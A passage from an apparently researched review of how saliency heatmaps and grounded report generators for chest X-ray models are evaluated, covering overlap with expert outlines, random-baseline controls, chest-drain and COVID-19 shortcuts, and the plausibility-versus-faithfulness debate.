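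To test repeatability, the researchers trained Inception-v3 twice from different random starts and compared the two heatmaps for each film. On the pneumothorax films, the mean SSIM ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI. The outputs of two separately trained localisation models had an SSIM of 0.976. When the researchers compared heatmaps from Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, XRAI's SSIM fell to 0.487. A hospital that updated its classifier could therefore see quite different explanations for the same films, even if the accuracy barely changed.

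Two equally accurate networks can rely on different features, in which case faithful heatmaps should differ, so low repeatability doesn't necessarily indicate a flaw in the heatmap method. Nor is high repeatability necessarily a merit, since the average mask would score a perfect 1 because it never changes. On the pneumothorax films, XRAI's maps from a trained network were more similar to those from a random network (0.814) than to those from a second trained network (0.643). The comparison with localisation models also overstates the repeatability of those models. Their output for a small pneumothorax should be dark almost everywhere, and two mostly dark images score as similar even if they differ near the lesion.

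### Networks trained on outlines

A localisation model can test whether a heatmap scores badly because the disease is hard to see on the film. For pneumothorax, the researchers trained a U-Net, a standard network for outlining structures in medical images, on the same films as the classifier but with the outlines included. It scored 0.404, almost twice XRAI's score. For pneumonia, they trained RetinaNet, which predicts boxes, and it also scored significantly higher than every heatmap. The films therefore contained information about location that the heatmaps did not show.

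The models that located disease better also detected it at least as well. The U-Net had an AUROC of 0.893 for pneumothorax, compared with 0.889 for the Inception classifier, and RetinaNet had 0.949 for pneumonia, compared with 0.936. The researchers recommended using a localisation model whenever users want to know where the disease is. This is sensible advice if a hospital has enough annotated films. But a U-Net's outline doesn't explain a separate classifier's decision, so it can't replace the heatmap for someone checking whether that classifier relies on chest drains.

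### The human benchmark on CheXlocalize

Saporta and colleagues measured how well radiologists score on ten chest X-ray findings, which the comparisons above do not show. Their study was first posted in 2021 and published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. It used the 668 test films of CheXpert, from 500 patients. Two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience drew the reference outlines. To provide a human benchmark, three others, with 9, 10 and 18 years of experience, independently outlined the same findings and marked the single most representative point for each. The dataset of annotated films is called CheXlocalize.

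Saporta and colleagues tested seven heatmap methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, and two methods that pass the score back through the network layer by layer, DeepLIFT and Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation. They tested Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients on three kinds of network, and the other four on DenseNet-121 only. To get the best results, they averaged the predictions and maps of several trained versions of each network. They thresholded the heatmaps with Otsu's method to measure IoU with the reference, and also measured hit rate. The main analysis included only true positives.

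Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 generally did best. Averaged over the ten findings, its IoU was 24.0% below the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 18.2% to 29.6%), and its hit rate was 29.4% below (23.1% to 35.5%). Its IoU was significantly lower than the benchmark for five findings and significantly higher for two, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation. Its hit rate was significantly lower for seven findings and significantly higher for none. The largest gap was in IoU for lung lesions such as nodules, at 76.2% below the benchmark. For every finding, averaging over several versions of the network gave a higher IoU than the best single network.

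The classifier's accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of its maps. For support devices, such as pacemakers, catheters and breathing tubes, the AUROC was 0.969, among the highest of the ten findings, but the IoU was 0.163 and the hit rate 0.355. A coarse map can't trace a thin wire, so a low IoU is expected. The hit rate, however, requires only that the map's brightest point fall on the device, and radiologists placed a point there in 93% of cases. A classifier may need to recognise only a short piece of a tube, but an accurate map should still be brightest on that piece. In the later study by Wienholt and colleagues, whose patch map shows directly how each square of the film contributes to the score, the hit rate for devices was 0.668. Grad-CAM reached only 0.272 on a standard version of their network. The networks differ, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that Grad-CAM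 is part of the reason for the low hit rate.

### Small and complicated shapes

Saporta and colleagues also examined which lesions caused the most trouble. They measured the size of each finding, the number of separate areas it formed, and two properties of its shape. For the shape, they fitted the smallest possible rectangle around the outline. Elongation is the rectangle's longer side divided by its shorter side, and irrectangularity is the share of the rectangle that the finding leaves empty:

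$$\text{irrectangularity}=1-\frac{\text{area of finding}}{\text{area of rectangle}}$$

A rim of air that forms a quarter-circle arc, 1 centimetre wide with an outer radius of 10 centimetres, has an elongation of 3.9 and an irrectangularity of 0.71. A square nodule would have values of 1 and 0.

They rescaled each property to run from 0 to 1 within each kind of finding, then fitted a separate straight line relating it to IoU. The slope for size was 0.566, so the fitted IoU was 0.566 higher for the largest finding of a kind than for the smallest. The slope was −0.425 for elongation and −0.256 for irrectangularity. The number of separate areas had no significant effect.

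Part of this comes from IoU, because a small error lowers the score more on a thin region. But small size, elongation and irregular shape also widened the gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists, who were scored with the same metric. The heatmaps therefore had an additional problem with such findings, and their low resolution is a likely cause. The slopes can't be added, because each comes from a separate analysis and small findings may also be the thin ones.

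Higher predicted probabilities from the model also went with higher IoUs for all ten findings, with an overall rank correlation of 0.285. Saporta and colleagues suggested that heatmaps might be safer to use when a model makes a positive prediction with high confidence. But the correlation arises partly because, in this analysis, they blanked any map whose predicted probability fell below a chosen limit, and a blank map over real disease has an IoU of 0. The hit rate doesn't have this problem, and it was positively correlated with predicted probability for only four of the ten findings.

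### Limits of the human benchmark

Grad-CAM's IoU for consolidation was 128.1% above the human benchmark, or more than double, so the benchmark is not a ceiling. The benchmark was low for consolidation because the benchmark readers often disagreed with the experts who drew the reference outlines. When the readers marked their single best point, it fell inside the reference outline only 51% of the time.

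The size of the outlines may also have helped Grad-CAM. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) compared the two sets of CheXlocalize annotations and found that the benchmark readers typically drew smaller outlines, although both groups had received the same instructions. The median area was 68% of the reference area, and at that ratio the IoU can't exceed 0.68. A heatmap that spreads too far could therefore match a large reference outline better than a radiologist's tighter outline does. Grad-CAM did not significantly beat the benchmark on hit rate for any finding, including consolidation, which fits this explanation because extra area doesn't improve the hit rate.

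Differences between readers also explain why the highest human IoU for any finding was only 0.720, for an enlarged heart. A heatmap with that IoU would match an expert, though the score might look mediocre on a scale from 0 to 1. Each score should therefore be compared with the human benchmark for the same finding. Where that benchmark is as low as it is for consolidation, a better reference is needed before ranking methods on that finding.

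The benchmark readers also had an advantage over a doctor in practice, because they knew which findings were present. This was reasonable for a comparison with heatmaps, which also start from a named finding. The benchmark therefore measures agreement about location, not how often a radiologist would have noticed the disease.

Only 11 cases had pneumothorax, a finding for which location matters so much. The radiologists' hit rate was 1.000, but 11 hits out of 11 would be compatible with a true rate as low as about 72%. A heatmap's score on the same cases would be no more precise.

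### Moving the model's own box

Qiu updated the idea behind the average mask with a control that needs no training annotations. The method draws a box around the largest highlighted area of a heatmap, then moves the box, without resizing it, to a shifted position, a random position or the centre of the film. For each finding, the heatmap has to score higher than the best of these positions. Because the boxes are the same size, any difference in score comes from their position.

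On the NIH films, which have 984 expert boxes for eight findings, Qiu counted a success when the IoU was at least 0.1. Averaged over the findings, Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 succeeded in 53% of cases and the moved boxes in 36%. A method could therefore get about two thirds of Grad-CAM's score without looking for the disease. For enlarged hearts, a moved box from class activation mapping (a predecessor of Grad-CAM) succeeded every time on a looser measure, the share of the predicted box that lies inside the annotation, because hearts are large and always in roughly the same place.

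Qiu therefore left out the heart and tested the other seven findings separately. Across three kinds of network and both measures, Grad-CAM and class activation mapping beat the moved boxes on only two to four of the seven. On CheXlocalize, they beat the moved boxes on two or three of eight to ten findings. By the looser measure, Grad-CAM's average there was 0.598, slightly below the 0.606 its boxes scored after being moved.

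Radiologists passed the test more often, so it isn't impossibly strict. Their boxes scored higher than the moved ones on four to seven of the seven or eight findings tested, depending on which radiologists supplied the reference. By IoU, the benchmark readers passed on seven of eight findings when Qiu scored them against the reference outlines. When Qiu swapped the two groups, the number fell to four. The swap meant that the larger outlines were being moved, and a large box often overlaps the target wherever it lands.

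A low score can also hide real information about location. Grad-CAM succeeded on only 13% of nodules, but in each of three training runs its box succeeded on 7 to 10 nodules where the other box failed, and the other box never succeeded where Grad-CAM's failed.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Newer results on CheXlocalize show no clear progress since the original study. The table gives hit rates for several classifiers. The first four rows are averages over nine findings, excluding support devices, and the last two pool 520 individual findings.

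| Study and map | Hit rate | Radiologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saporta and colleagues, Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 | 0.599 | 0.801 |
| Wienholt and colleagues, Grad-CAM on EfficientNetV2-S | 0.387 | 0.801 |
| Wienholt and colleagues, better of two patch maps | 0.478 | 0.801 |
| Square chosen at random | 0.119 | 0.801 |
| Chapagai and colleagues, Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 | 0.575 | 0.888 |
| Chapagai and colleagues, Grad-CAM on a vision transformer | 0.381 | 0.888 |

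In *Beyond Diagnosis*, Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025) report the averages across the nine findings for the original study and the random baseline. They also report a hit rate of 0.497 for GPT-5, a general-purpose model that they asked to name a square on a grid.

Wienholt and colleagues present their patch map as an improvement in locating disease, and it did beat Grad-CAM on a comparable network. But the older Grad-CAM maps from Saporta and colleagues scored higher than either, probably in part because that study averaged the maps of many trained networks. The published result would have been a much stronger baseline than Wienholt and colleagues' own Grad-CAM maps, so a new method should be compared with both.

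Chapagai and colleagues found similar diagnostic accuracy for their two networks, with average AUROCs of 0.847 and 0.837 at the training hospital, but the transformer's Grad-CAM maps were much worse at locating findings than DenseNet-121's. Results also varied by hospital and finding. DenseNet-121's hit rate on all annotated findings was 0.541 at Stanford and 0.327 in Hanoi. Its hit rate was 0.964 for enlarged hearts on the NIH films and 0.053 for thickened pleura in Hanoi. Because even a badly placed box can score well on hearts, an average that includes many of them may reflect the test set more than the quality of the heatmaps.

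*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) compares several heatmap methods with expert masks on chest X-rays and finds that larger networks don't consistently produce heatmaps that match the masks better.

The most favourable recent figure comes from a large Thai system trained only on image labels. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) reports that the system's heatmaps located 77.9% of lesions at an IoU threshold of 0.5, on 4,549 annotated cases with six conditions. They also marked an average of 0.58 non-lesion areas per film. Pneumothorax was again the weakest, at 63.6%. Qiu found that Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 reached the same IoU for only 12% of the NIH boxes. The films, findings and annotations all differ, so the Thai model may be much better at locating disease, or its test may be much easier.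 Moving its boxes to other positions on the same films would help to show which.

Qiu also built a map that scored higher than Grad-CAM. It multiplies the class activation map by a second map showing how unusual each part of the film is compared with 1,000 other films. The second map comes from a network trained without disease labels. On the NIH films, the combined map raised the success rate at an IoU of 0.1 from 53% to 60%. To test faithfulness, Qiu compared the heatmaps with occlusion maps of the same classifier. The combined map had a lower correlation with them (0.154) than Grad-CAM did (0.205). The second map improved the overlap by adding information that the classifier did not use.

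## What an overlap score can and cannot show

Qiu's combined map was a better guide to the disease than Grad-CAM, but it probably explained the classifier less well. Treating a higher overlap score as the sign of a better explanation requires several assumptions, each of which is false for some common finding.

### The assumptions behind the score

One assumption is that a sound model has to use the region the expert outlined. A large pneumothorax can push the heart and windpipe towards the other side of the chest. Radiologists treat this displacement as a warning sign, and a model could detect such cases from it without using the air itself. An accurate heatmap would then be brightest in the middle of the chest and could score 0 against an outline of the air. (The model would miss the many pneumothoraces that displace nothing, but an accuracy test is the way to find that out.)

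A model that uses the outlined region may also need evidence from outside it. Doctors usually judge whether a heart is enlarged by dividing its width by the width of the chest, and on a standard chest X-ray a ratio above 0.5 counts as enlarged. A heart 16 centimetres wide is enlarged in a chest 30 centimetres wide (0.53) but not in one 34 centimetres wide (0.47). A model that makes the same comparison needs the inner edges of the ribs, which lie outside any outline of the heart.

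A high overlap score also does not show that the heatmap reflects the model. XRAI, for example, had the best overlap with outlined pneumothorax but failed the weight randomisation test.

An overlap score also assumes that location is the reason for the diagnosis. Jin and colleagues tested heatmaps on a model that classifies brain tumours as high-grade or low-grade. The tumour lies inside its outline in both cases, so a heatmap centred on it fits either answer equally well. Telling COVID-19 from other kinds of pneumonia raises the same problem, because both cloud the lungs. In such tasks, overlap can show at most that the model used the right part of the image, not which feature there determined the answer.

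A higher overlap score does not always make an explanation more useful. Radiologists can see the heart on any chest film, so a map that traces it twice as accurately gives them almost no new information. A vague patch over a small nodule hidden behind the heart might have an IoU of 0.05 and still lead a radiologist to change the report.

### Who is to blame for a low score

Suppose a classifier detects pneumothorax with a perfect AUROC, but its heatmaps rarely overlap the outlined air. Saporta and colleagues describe three possible explanations. The classifier may rely on something irrelevant, which the heatmap correctly shows. Or the classifier may rely on the air while the heatmap method highlights the wrong place. They call this the "nightmare scenario", because a hospital might reject a good classifier over an inaccurate heatmap. Or both may be at fault. Since the overlap score is low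 in all three cases, they conclude that researchers shouldn't rely on heatmaps to judge whether a model uses the right part of the image.

Wang and Wang produced an extreme case of a bad model whose map may be good. They took an untrained VGG-16, with random weights, and imperceptibly altered each test photograph to steer the network towards the right answer. It classified 99.96% of the altered photographs correctly, compared with 72.2% for a trained VGG-16 on the originals. The untrained network's Grad-CAM maps matched the objects far less well than the trained network's did. This weaker match isn't evidence against Grad-CAM, because a random network doesn't recognise objects and an accurate map of it shouldn't look as if it does.

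Beyond the causes Saporta and colleagues list, a low score can come from a sound model and an accurate map if the outline leaves out real evidence, such as the displaced heart. High scores are just as ambiguous, since the map may not depend on the model, or the model may rely on a shortcut that lies inside the outline. The table gives a test that would help identify each case, using pneumothorax as the example.

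| Score | What the model relies on | What the heatmap highlights | Test that would help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | The air | The wrong place | Cover the air, then the highlighted area, and see which lowers the prediction |
| Low | A drain outside the outline | The drain | Compare accuracy on films with and without drains |
| Low | A drain outside the outline | Neither the drain nor the air | Compare accuracy with and without drains, then cover the highlighted area |
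| Low | The displaced heart | The heart | Cover the heart, and ask a radiologist whether its position is a real sign |
| High | Anything | Edges in the film | Randomise the weights and see whether the map changes |
| High | A shortcut inside the outline | The shortcut | Test the model where the shortcut no longer accompanies the disease |
| High | The air | The air | Run all of these tests and find no fault |

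Editing the image can help show whether a low overlap score comes from the model or the heatmap, which the score alone cannot. Suppose a chest X-ray shows a drain and a separate pocket of air, and the model gives a 0.90 probability of pneumothorax. When an image editor replaces the air with normal lung, the probability falls only to 0.86. When the air is restored and the drain removed, it falls to 0.30. The model evidently relies on the drain, so a heatmap that marks the drain is right. If the two results were reversed, the same heatmap would be wrong. Unrealistic edits would make this comparison hard to interpret, as they do in deletion tests. The comparison also needs a version with both features removed, because a model that can use either one may barely react to losing the other.

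### Chest drains and COVID-19

The drain example is realistic. In the test films of Rueckel and colleagues, 74.9% of patients with a one-sided pneumothorax had a chest tube, compared with 12.7% of those without a pneumothorax. Given these rates, a detector that reported only whether a tube was present would have an AUROC of 0.81. This is higher than the best established algorithm's 0.778, but the detector would be useless for finding a new pneumothorax.

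Rueckel and colleagues also compared the two hardest groups: films with an untreated pneumothorax and films with a tube but no pneumothorax. An intermediate version of their system couldn't tell these apart at all, whatever the size of the pneumothorax. Its AUROC rose as high as 0.856 when every pneumothorax film had a tube and no healthy film did.

Other researchers have found the same dependence in several datasets and models. On films from CheXpert, *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports an AUROC of 0.85 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* reports that CheXNet performed poorly on pneumothorax cases without tubes and improved as the share of cases with tubes rose. These differences could also arise because treated cases are easier to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) offers more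 direct evidence, because its models gave higher pneumothorax scores to films with drains whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* found signs of the same problem in MedCLIP, a newer model trained on medical images and text. In its later layers, healthy films with a drain received higher confidence than healthy films without one.

For a classifier like these, a heatmap that marks the drain and misses the air may show exactly what the classifier relied on. A developer who switched to an explanation method that marked the air would raise the overlap score but hide the classifier's reliance on the drain.

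Heatmaps have exposed shortcuts in COVID-19 classifiers. *Optimising Chest X-Rays for Image Analysis by Identifying and Removing Confounding Factors* (2022) shows a model making wrong predictions on unprocessed films because it focused on signals outside the lungs. Cropping the film to the lungs removes only the shortcuts that lie outside them.

Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images*, tried this remedy by cropping each film to a box around the lungs, which removed most of the letters, dates and arrows near the corners. They then trained a network to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia, with all the COVID-19 films from a German collection and all the pneumonia films from the NIH. The AUROC was 1.00 on new films from the same two sources but 0.38, worse than guessing, on films from other sources.

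A second network was trained on two Spanish collections that came from the same regional health system and had been processed the same way. Its AUROC was 0.96 on familiar sources and 0.63 on unfamiliar ones. Making the sources more alike had helped, but the network still seemed to depend heavily on where a film came from. Ben Ahmed and colleagues suspect that the clues included the patient's age and traces of image processing. Age was an especially easy clue in some earlier studies, because their pneumonia films came from children aged one to five while the COVID-19 patients averaged over 40.

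Image processing can leave traces in every pixel, including those inside an outline of infected lung. If a network used those traces, its heatmap could still overlap the outline well and give false reassurance. Ben Ahmed and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a version of their network retrained on some of the new sources, but the results were inconclusive. They learned far more about the shortcut by changing the source of the test films.

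### The case against plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a 2020 paper on language systems, warned that conflating plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous. Researchers could accept that warning and still report plausibility as a separate virtue. In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (XAI is short for explainable AI), Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) go further and argue that researchers should stop using plausibility to evaluate or optimise explanation methods.

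They argue that an explanation of a model should be judged against the model's own decision process, whereas a diagnosis should be judged against the patient's disease. They compare an explanation method to a telescope, which should reveal what is there. An expert's outline describes the disease, so it is the wrong standard for an explanation method. Overlap also depends on both the model and the heatmap method, so it can't be used to grade the method separately.

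A more practical objection is that if a method makes every heatmap more convincing, that includes the heatmaps for wrong predictions. People tend to assume that a convincing explanation comes with a correct conclusion, so a doctor may then accept the model's error. Jin and colleagues call these heatmaps misleading explanations.

A study of 35 neurosurgeons grading brain tumours on MRI scans looked for evidence that plausible heatmaps persuade doctors to agree with an AI. Each doctor made a first judgement, saw the AI's prediction and heatmap, rated from 0 to 10 how closely the map matched their clinical judgement, and then made a final decision. The average rating was 6.45 in the 649 decisions that agreed with the AI and 3.82 in the 95 that did not. Agreement was also more common with plausible maps in an analysis that adjusted for how easy each scan was. These results are consistent with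 plausible maps persuading doctors but do not prove it, because many of the doctors had probably reached the AI's answer before they saw the map, and a doctor who already agrees with a prediction may rate its map more generously.

Jin and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. Suppose a doctor accepts the AI's answer with probability $a$ and otherwise relies on their own judgement. If the map is equally plausible for right and wrong predictions, $a$ is the same for both, and the accuracy of doctor and AI together is

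$$A_{\text{team}}=a\,A_{\text{AI}}+(1-a)\,A_{\text{doctor}}$$

This is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the better of the two. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, a doctor who is right 80% of the time and $a=0.7$, the team is right 83.5% of the time. The hospital would do better to let the AI decide alone. Now suppose the maps are more plausible when the AI is right, so that the doctor accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. If their errors are independent, the team's accuracy is

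$$0.85\times0.9+0.85\times0.1\times0.8+0.15\times0.6\times0.8=0.905$$

and the team beats both. What matters is therefore whether plausibility rises and falls with correctness, and raising it across the board achieves nothing.

The theorem assumes that a doctor uses only the map to decide whether to accept the AI's answer, but real doctors also have the scan. A doctor who accepts the AI's answer mainly on cases they find difficult could be more accurate than either the AI or the doctor alone, even if the maps carried no information about the AI's errors. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the decision is simplified.

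Overlap may carry some information about a model's errors, but not much. In earlier work on brain tumours and knee injuries, Jin and colleagues found that the share of the heatmap inside the lesion did not differ significantly between right and wrong predictions. In another analysis, on brain tumours, they found correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4 between plausibility and the probability the model gave to the right answer.

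They also found that, among 16 heatmap methods for the tumour model, those with higher average overlap produced more misleading explanations. This is only limited evidence against those methods. If overlap has little to do with whether a prediction is correct, a method with higher average overlap will have higher overlap on both wrong and right predictions. And when a model bases a wrong grade on the tumour, a faithful heatmap should highlight the tumour. It is fair to call that map misleading because of its effect on a doctor, but the heatmap method has worked correctly.

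### Why some researchers would keep it

Plausibility is worth keeping mainly because people have to make sense of the explanation. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that an explanation must be intelligible to be useful, and that intelligibility requires plausibility. Dembinsky and colleagues also keep it as a criterion, arguing that it helps users accept and interpret explanations.

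Jin and colleagues dispute the claim that an explanation has to be plausible to be intelligible. Their example is a classifier that tells bees from flies, with a heatmap that highlights a flower. The heatmap is baffling on its own, but a user understands it immediately if a caption says that the model used the flower, even though nobody would accept a flower as proof of a bee. A caption reading "chest drain" could do the same for a pneumothorax map. The example answers the claim well, but it is less helpful for the heatmaps that hospitals mostly receive, which have no captions.

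Doctors also need something they can check. A radiologist can't inspect a network's weights, but can look at a highlighted patch and decide whether the image shows air there. If it does, they have found evidence for the diagnosis, even if the model relied on something else. Overlap is a reasonable measure of how well the map points doctors to such evidence, although a localisation model can usually point to it better.

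Comparing maps with outlines can also expose shortcuts. If a method has passed faithfulness tests and its maps for a pneumothorax classifier repeatedly highlight chest drains, the low overlap is a useful warning that the classifier may be relying on the drains. Jin and colleagues accept this use, and would measure whether overlap helps someone reach a stated goal, such as detecting a bias or catching a wrong prediction. Tests with planted tags are one way to measure this.

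Researchers can also find such faults without heatmaps. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the test films by the network's internal features, without using drain labels. Among the pneumothorax films, 17% of those in a group with many errors had drains, compared with 84% in a group with few errors. Someone still had to look at the films to recognise what separated the groups.

The disagreement is narrower than the title of Jin and colleagues' paper suggests. Their objection is strongest when a developer picks the heatmap method with the highest overlap for a fixed model, because the model does not improve and its errors may become more convincing. The objection is much weaker when someone uses a trustworthy method to look for faults in the model.

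### Training a model to raise its overlap

Developers can also train the model differently and leave the heatmap method unchanged. Jin and colleagues accept that this may teach the model better features, although it doesn't improve the heatmap method.

Faruqui and Dubey trained DenseNet-121 in this way on seven findings from VinDr-CXR. During training, they produced a Grad-CAM map for each diseased film and added a penalty for highlighting anything outside the radiologists' boxes:

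$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\alpha\left(1-\frac{|H\cap M|}{|H|}\right)$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, $H$ is the top half of the map, $M$ is the area covered by the boxes, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the new penalty. The fraction is the precision of the map. Faruqui and Dubey used this precision as a training target and also as one of the three scores for judging the results.

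They trained 224 models, covering eight training objectives, four values of $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 1, and the seven findings. In their example of fluid around the lungs, the penalty made the map much more concentrated and lowered peak accuracy by about 1%. Across all findings, the median accuracy stayed steady as $\alpha$ rose, but the mean fell slightly and the results varied more.

A higher $\alpha$ also raised the share of the whole map's intensity that lay inside the boxes. But it reduced the number of boxes the map touched and lowered the precision of the top half, even though the penalty is meant to raise that precision. Faruqui and Dubey describe this as a trade-off between broad and concentrated maps. The penalty's formula may be part of the reason. Each cell of the map is either in the top half or not, so a small change to the network usually leaves the penalty unchanged and provides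 little signal for training.

They describe the improvement as one in "spatial faithfulness", but all three scores compare maps with boxes and therefore measure plausibility. They report no deletion test and no test on films from another hospital. A network might satisfy the penalty while still using its shortcut. Each cell in the last grid of DenseNet-121 draws on a large part of the film, so the network could in principle carry evidence about a drain into a cell over the lung. A network could also raise its score on two of the seven findings, an enlarged heart and an enlarged aorta, by always highlighting the same place, so the results need a comparison with the average mask.

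In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested whether models with better overlap rely less on a shortcut. They used chest films taken in two views, with the X-ray beam entering from the front or the back. In training, 90% of the films showing pneumonia came from one view, and in testing they reversed the pattern. A model that had learned the view instead of the disease would do worse than guessing.

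The researchers compared ordinary training with several remedies. GradMask penalises gradients outside the radiologists' boxes. ActDiff shuffles the pixels outside the boxes and penalises the network if its internal summary of the film changes. Adversarial training has the same aim but uses a second network trained to distinguish the shuffled films from the originals.

| Training | AUROC | IoU, plain gradient map | IoU, Integrated Gradients |
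| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Choosing between ActDiff and GradMask by heatmap overlap would have meant picking the less accurate model. GradMask gave the highest overlap, but its model did no better than chance, whereas ActDiff gave the most accurate model despite having the lowest overlap.

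A second experiment gave more support to overlap as a measure. Viviano and colleagues trained models to detect enlarged hearts when the disease was strongly linked to the hospital, using a circular mask that hid the edges of the film. GradMask and ActDiff both improved accuracy and overlap. But simply training on masked films gave the highest AUROC, 0.77 compared with 0.70 for ordinary training, and slightly lowered the IoU of the model's plain gradient maps.

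The shifts in these experiments were large and artificial, and Viviano and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions about other settings. It is also unclear whether the models or the maps were at fault, because the gradient maps may have failed to show what the better models had learned. Either way, the maps were a poor guide to which model would perform well on new films. The remedies could also reduce performance. When the view was unrelated to pneumonia, ordinary training reached 0.76 and ActDiff only 0.60.

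The best evidence that marking the location of disease can train a model to ignore a shortcut comes from tests that don't involve heatmaps. Rueckel and colleagues' intermediate system, which had outlines for 47% of its pneumothorax training films, scored 0.767 on one-sided cases with a tube and 0.601 on those without, a gap of 0.166. The gap was 0.061 in the final system, which had outlines for all of them, although films from additional clinics may account for some of the change. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* also credits annotated training films with making a detector less likely to mistake drains for pneumothorax.

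If a model was trained to increase overlap, a high score on new films shows that it has learned to produce heatmaps that fall inside the annotated boxes. That may be useful if doctors will use the heatmaps to decide where to look. To find out whether the model now relies on the disease, researchers need a measure that training did not reward. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses a suitable test set for pneumothorax, with equal numbers of films for each combination of disease (present or absent) and drain (present or absent). The drain carries no information about the diagnosis in that set, so a model that still depends on it will lose accuracy, regardless of where its heatmap is brightest.

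## Scoring written explanations that point to image regions

The heatmaps discussed so far come from calculations on a classifier that has already made its prediction. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and writes text, can include the explanation in its answer. It can write "small pneumothorax at the top of the right lung", add reasons, and give the coordinates of a box around the air.

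*MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024) introduced this task for whole chest X-ray reports. It defines a grounded report as a list of sentences that each describe at most one observation, with boxes for the observations that have a specific location, so "No pneumothorax" and "diffuse opacity" need no box. The model, also called MAIRA-2, divides the image into a grid of 100 by 100 positions and has a special token (a unit of text, like a word) for each row and column. When a sentence needs a box, the model writes the sentence and then the tokens for two corners of the box.

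Unlike a Grad-CAM map, a written box needs no threshold and can be as small as the diseased area. But Grad-CAM computes its map from values inside the network that made the prediction. MAIRA-2 learned to write boxes from examples drawn by annotators, so its training rewards boxes that look right to experts, whether or not the model used the marked region to write the sentence. MAIRA-2 also finishes the sentence before writing the coordinates. Some models use a different order, such as the one in *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which writes a box and findings for each region of the chest and then composes the report from these notes.

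### Matching sentences and regions

To score a grounded report, a program has to match each written finding to one in the radiologist's report, judge whether the statement is correct, and compare the regions. The matches aren't always one to one. In an example from *RadMatch* (2026), a scoring method for reports, the generated report describes two effusions (fluid around the lungs) separately and the reference report describes them together, so two generated findings match one reference finding. The generated report also omits "no pulmonary embolism", which counts as a critical omission because of the reason for the scan.

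RadFact, the scoring method that Bannur and colleagues introduced with MAIRA-2, uses a large language model to judge whether the reference report supports each generated sentence. It then calculates three kinds of precision:

$$\text{Logical precision}=\frac{\text{supported sentences}}{\text{all generated sentences}}$$

$$\text{Grounding precision}=\frac{\text{supported sentences with a correct box}}{\text{supported sentences with a box}}$$

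$$\text{Spatial precision}=\frac{\text{supported sentences with a correct box}}{\text{all generated sentences with a box}}$$

For recall, the language model checks the reference sentences against the generated report. A sentence's boxes are correct if at least half of their area lies inside the boxes of the matching sentences. A tiny box anywhere in the diseased area therefore counts as correct when measuring precision, and a box around the whole film counts as correct when measuring recall, so neither score is much use alone.

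Suppose a radiologist reports an enlarged heart, fluid at the base of the left lung and a small pneumothorax at the top of the right lung. A model misses the pneumothorax and writes three findings:

| Model's finding | In the reference? | Model's box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enlarged heart | Yes | On the heart, IoU 0.80 |
| Fluid at the base of the left lung | Yes | At the base of the right lung, IoU 0 |
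| Fracture of an upper right rib | No | Overlaps the reference box for the missed pneumothorax, IoU 0.30 |

The logical precision is 2/3, the grounding precision 1/2 and the spatial precision 1/3. The mean IoU depends on how the researchers treat unmatched findings:

| Rule | Calculation | Mean IoU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match by text and ignore unmatched findings | (0.80 + 0) / 2 | 0.40 |
| Match by text and count missed findings as 0 | (0.80 + 0 + 0) / 3 | 0.27 |
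| Match by text and count missed and invented findings as 0 | (0.80 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 | 0.20 |
| Match boxes by position and count unmatched reference boxes as 0 | (0.80 + 0.30 + 0) / 3 | 0.37 |

If the researchers ignore unmatched findings, deleting the correct sentence about fluid would double the score from 0.40 to 0.80. Counting missed findings as 0 removes the incentive to leave out correct sentences, and counting invented findings as 0 also penalises false alarms. Matching findings by position gives the invented fracture credit because it is near a pneumothorax that the model never mentioned.

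Published scores treat unmatched findings differently. *EviGround-CT* (2026), which links sentences to regions of chest CT scans, averages overlap only over findings whose category matches one in the reference. *RadSight* (2026) counts unmatched boxes, whether predicted or reference, as errors in its precision and recall. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints*, match findings by text first and count every unmatched reference finding as 0. Their IoU compares lists of anatomical regions, such as "left lung", instead of pixels. Their own model, RadCarve, scored 0.424 under this rule and 0.567 when they matched the regions without using the text.

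### Scores of current systems

On PadChest-GR, a public set with 915 test reports, 80.2% of MAIRA-2's boxed sentences with correct text also had a correct box, but its spatial precision, the share of all boxed sentences with both correct text and a correct box, was only 37.1%. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that roughly 46% of the boxed sentences had correct text. The same calculation gives 49% on a private test set from US hospitals, although more than 70% of all sentences there were correct, probably because many sentences without boxes report normal findings, which are easier to get right. MAIRA-2's main problem was therefore drawing boxes for findings the reference report didn't support.

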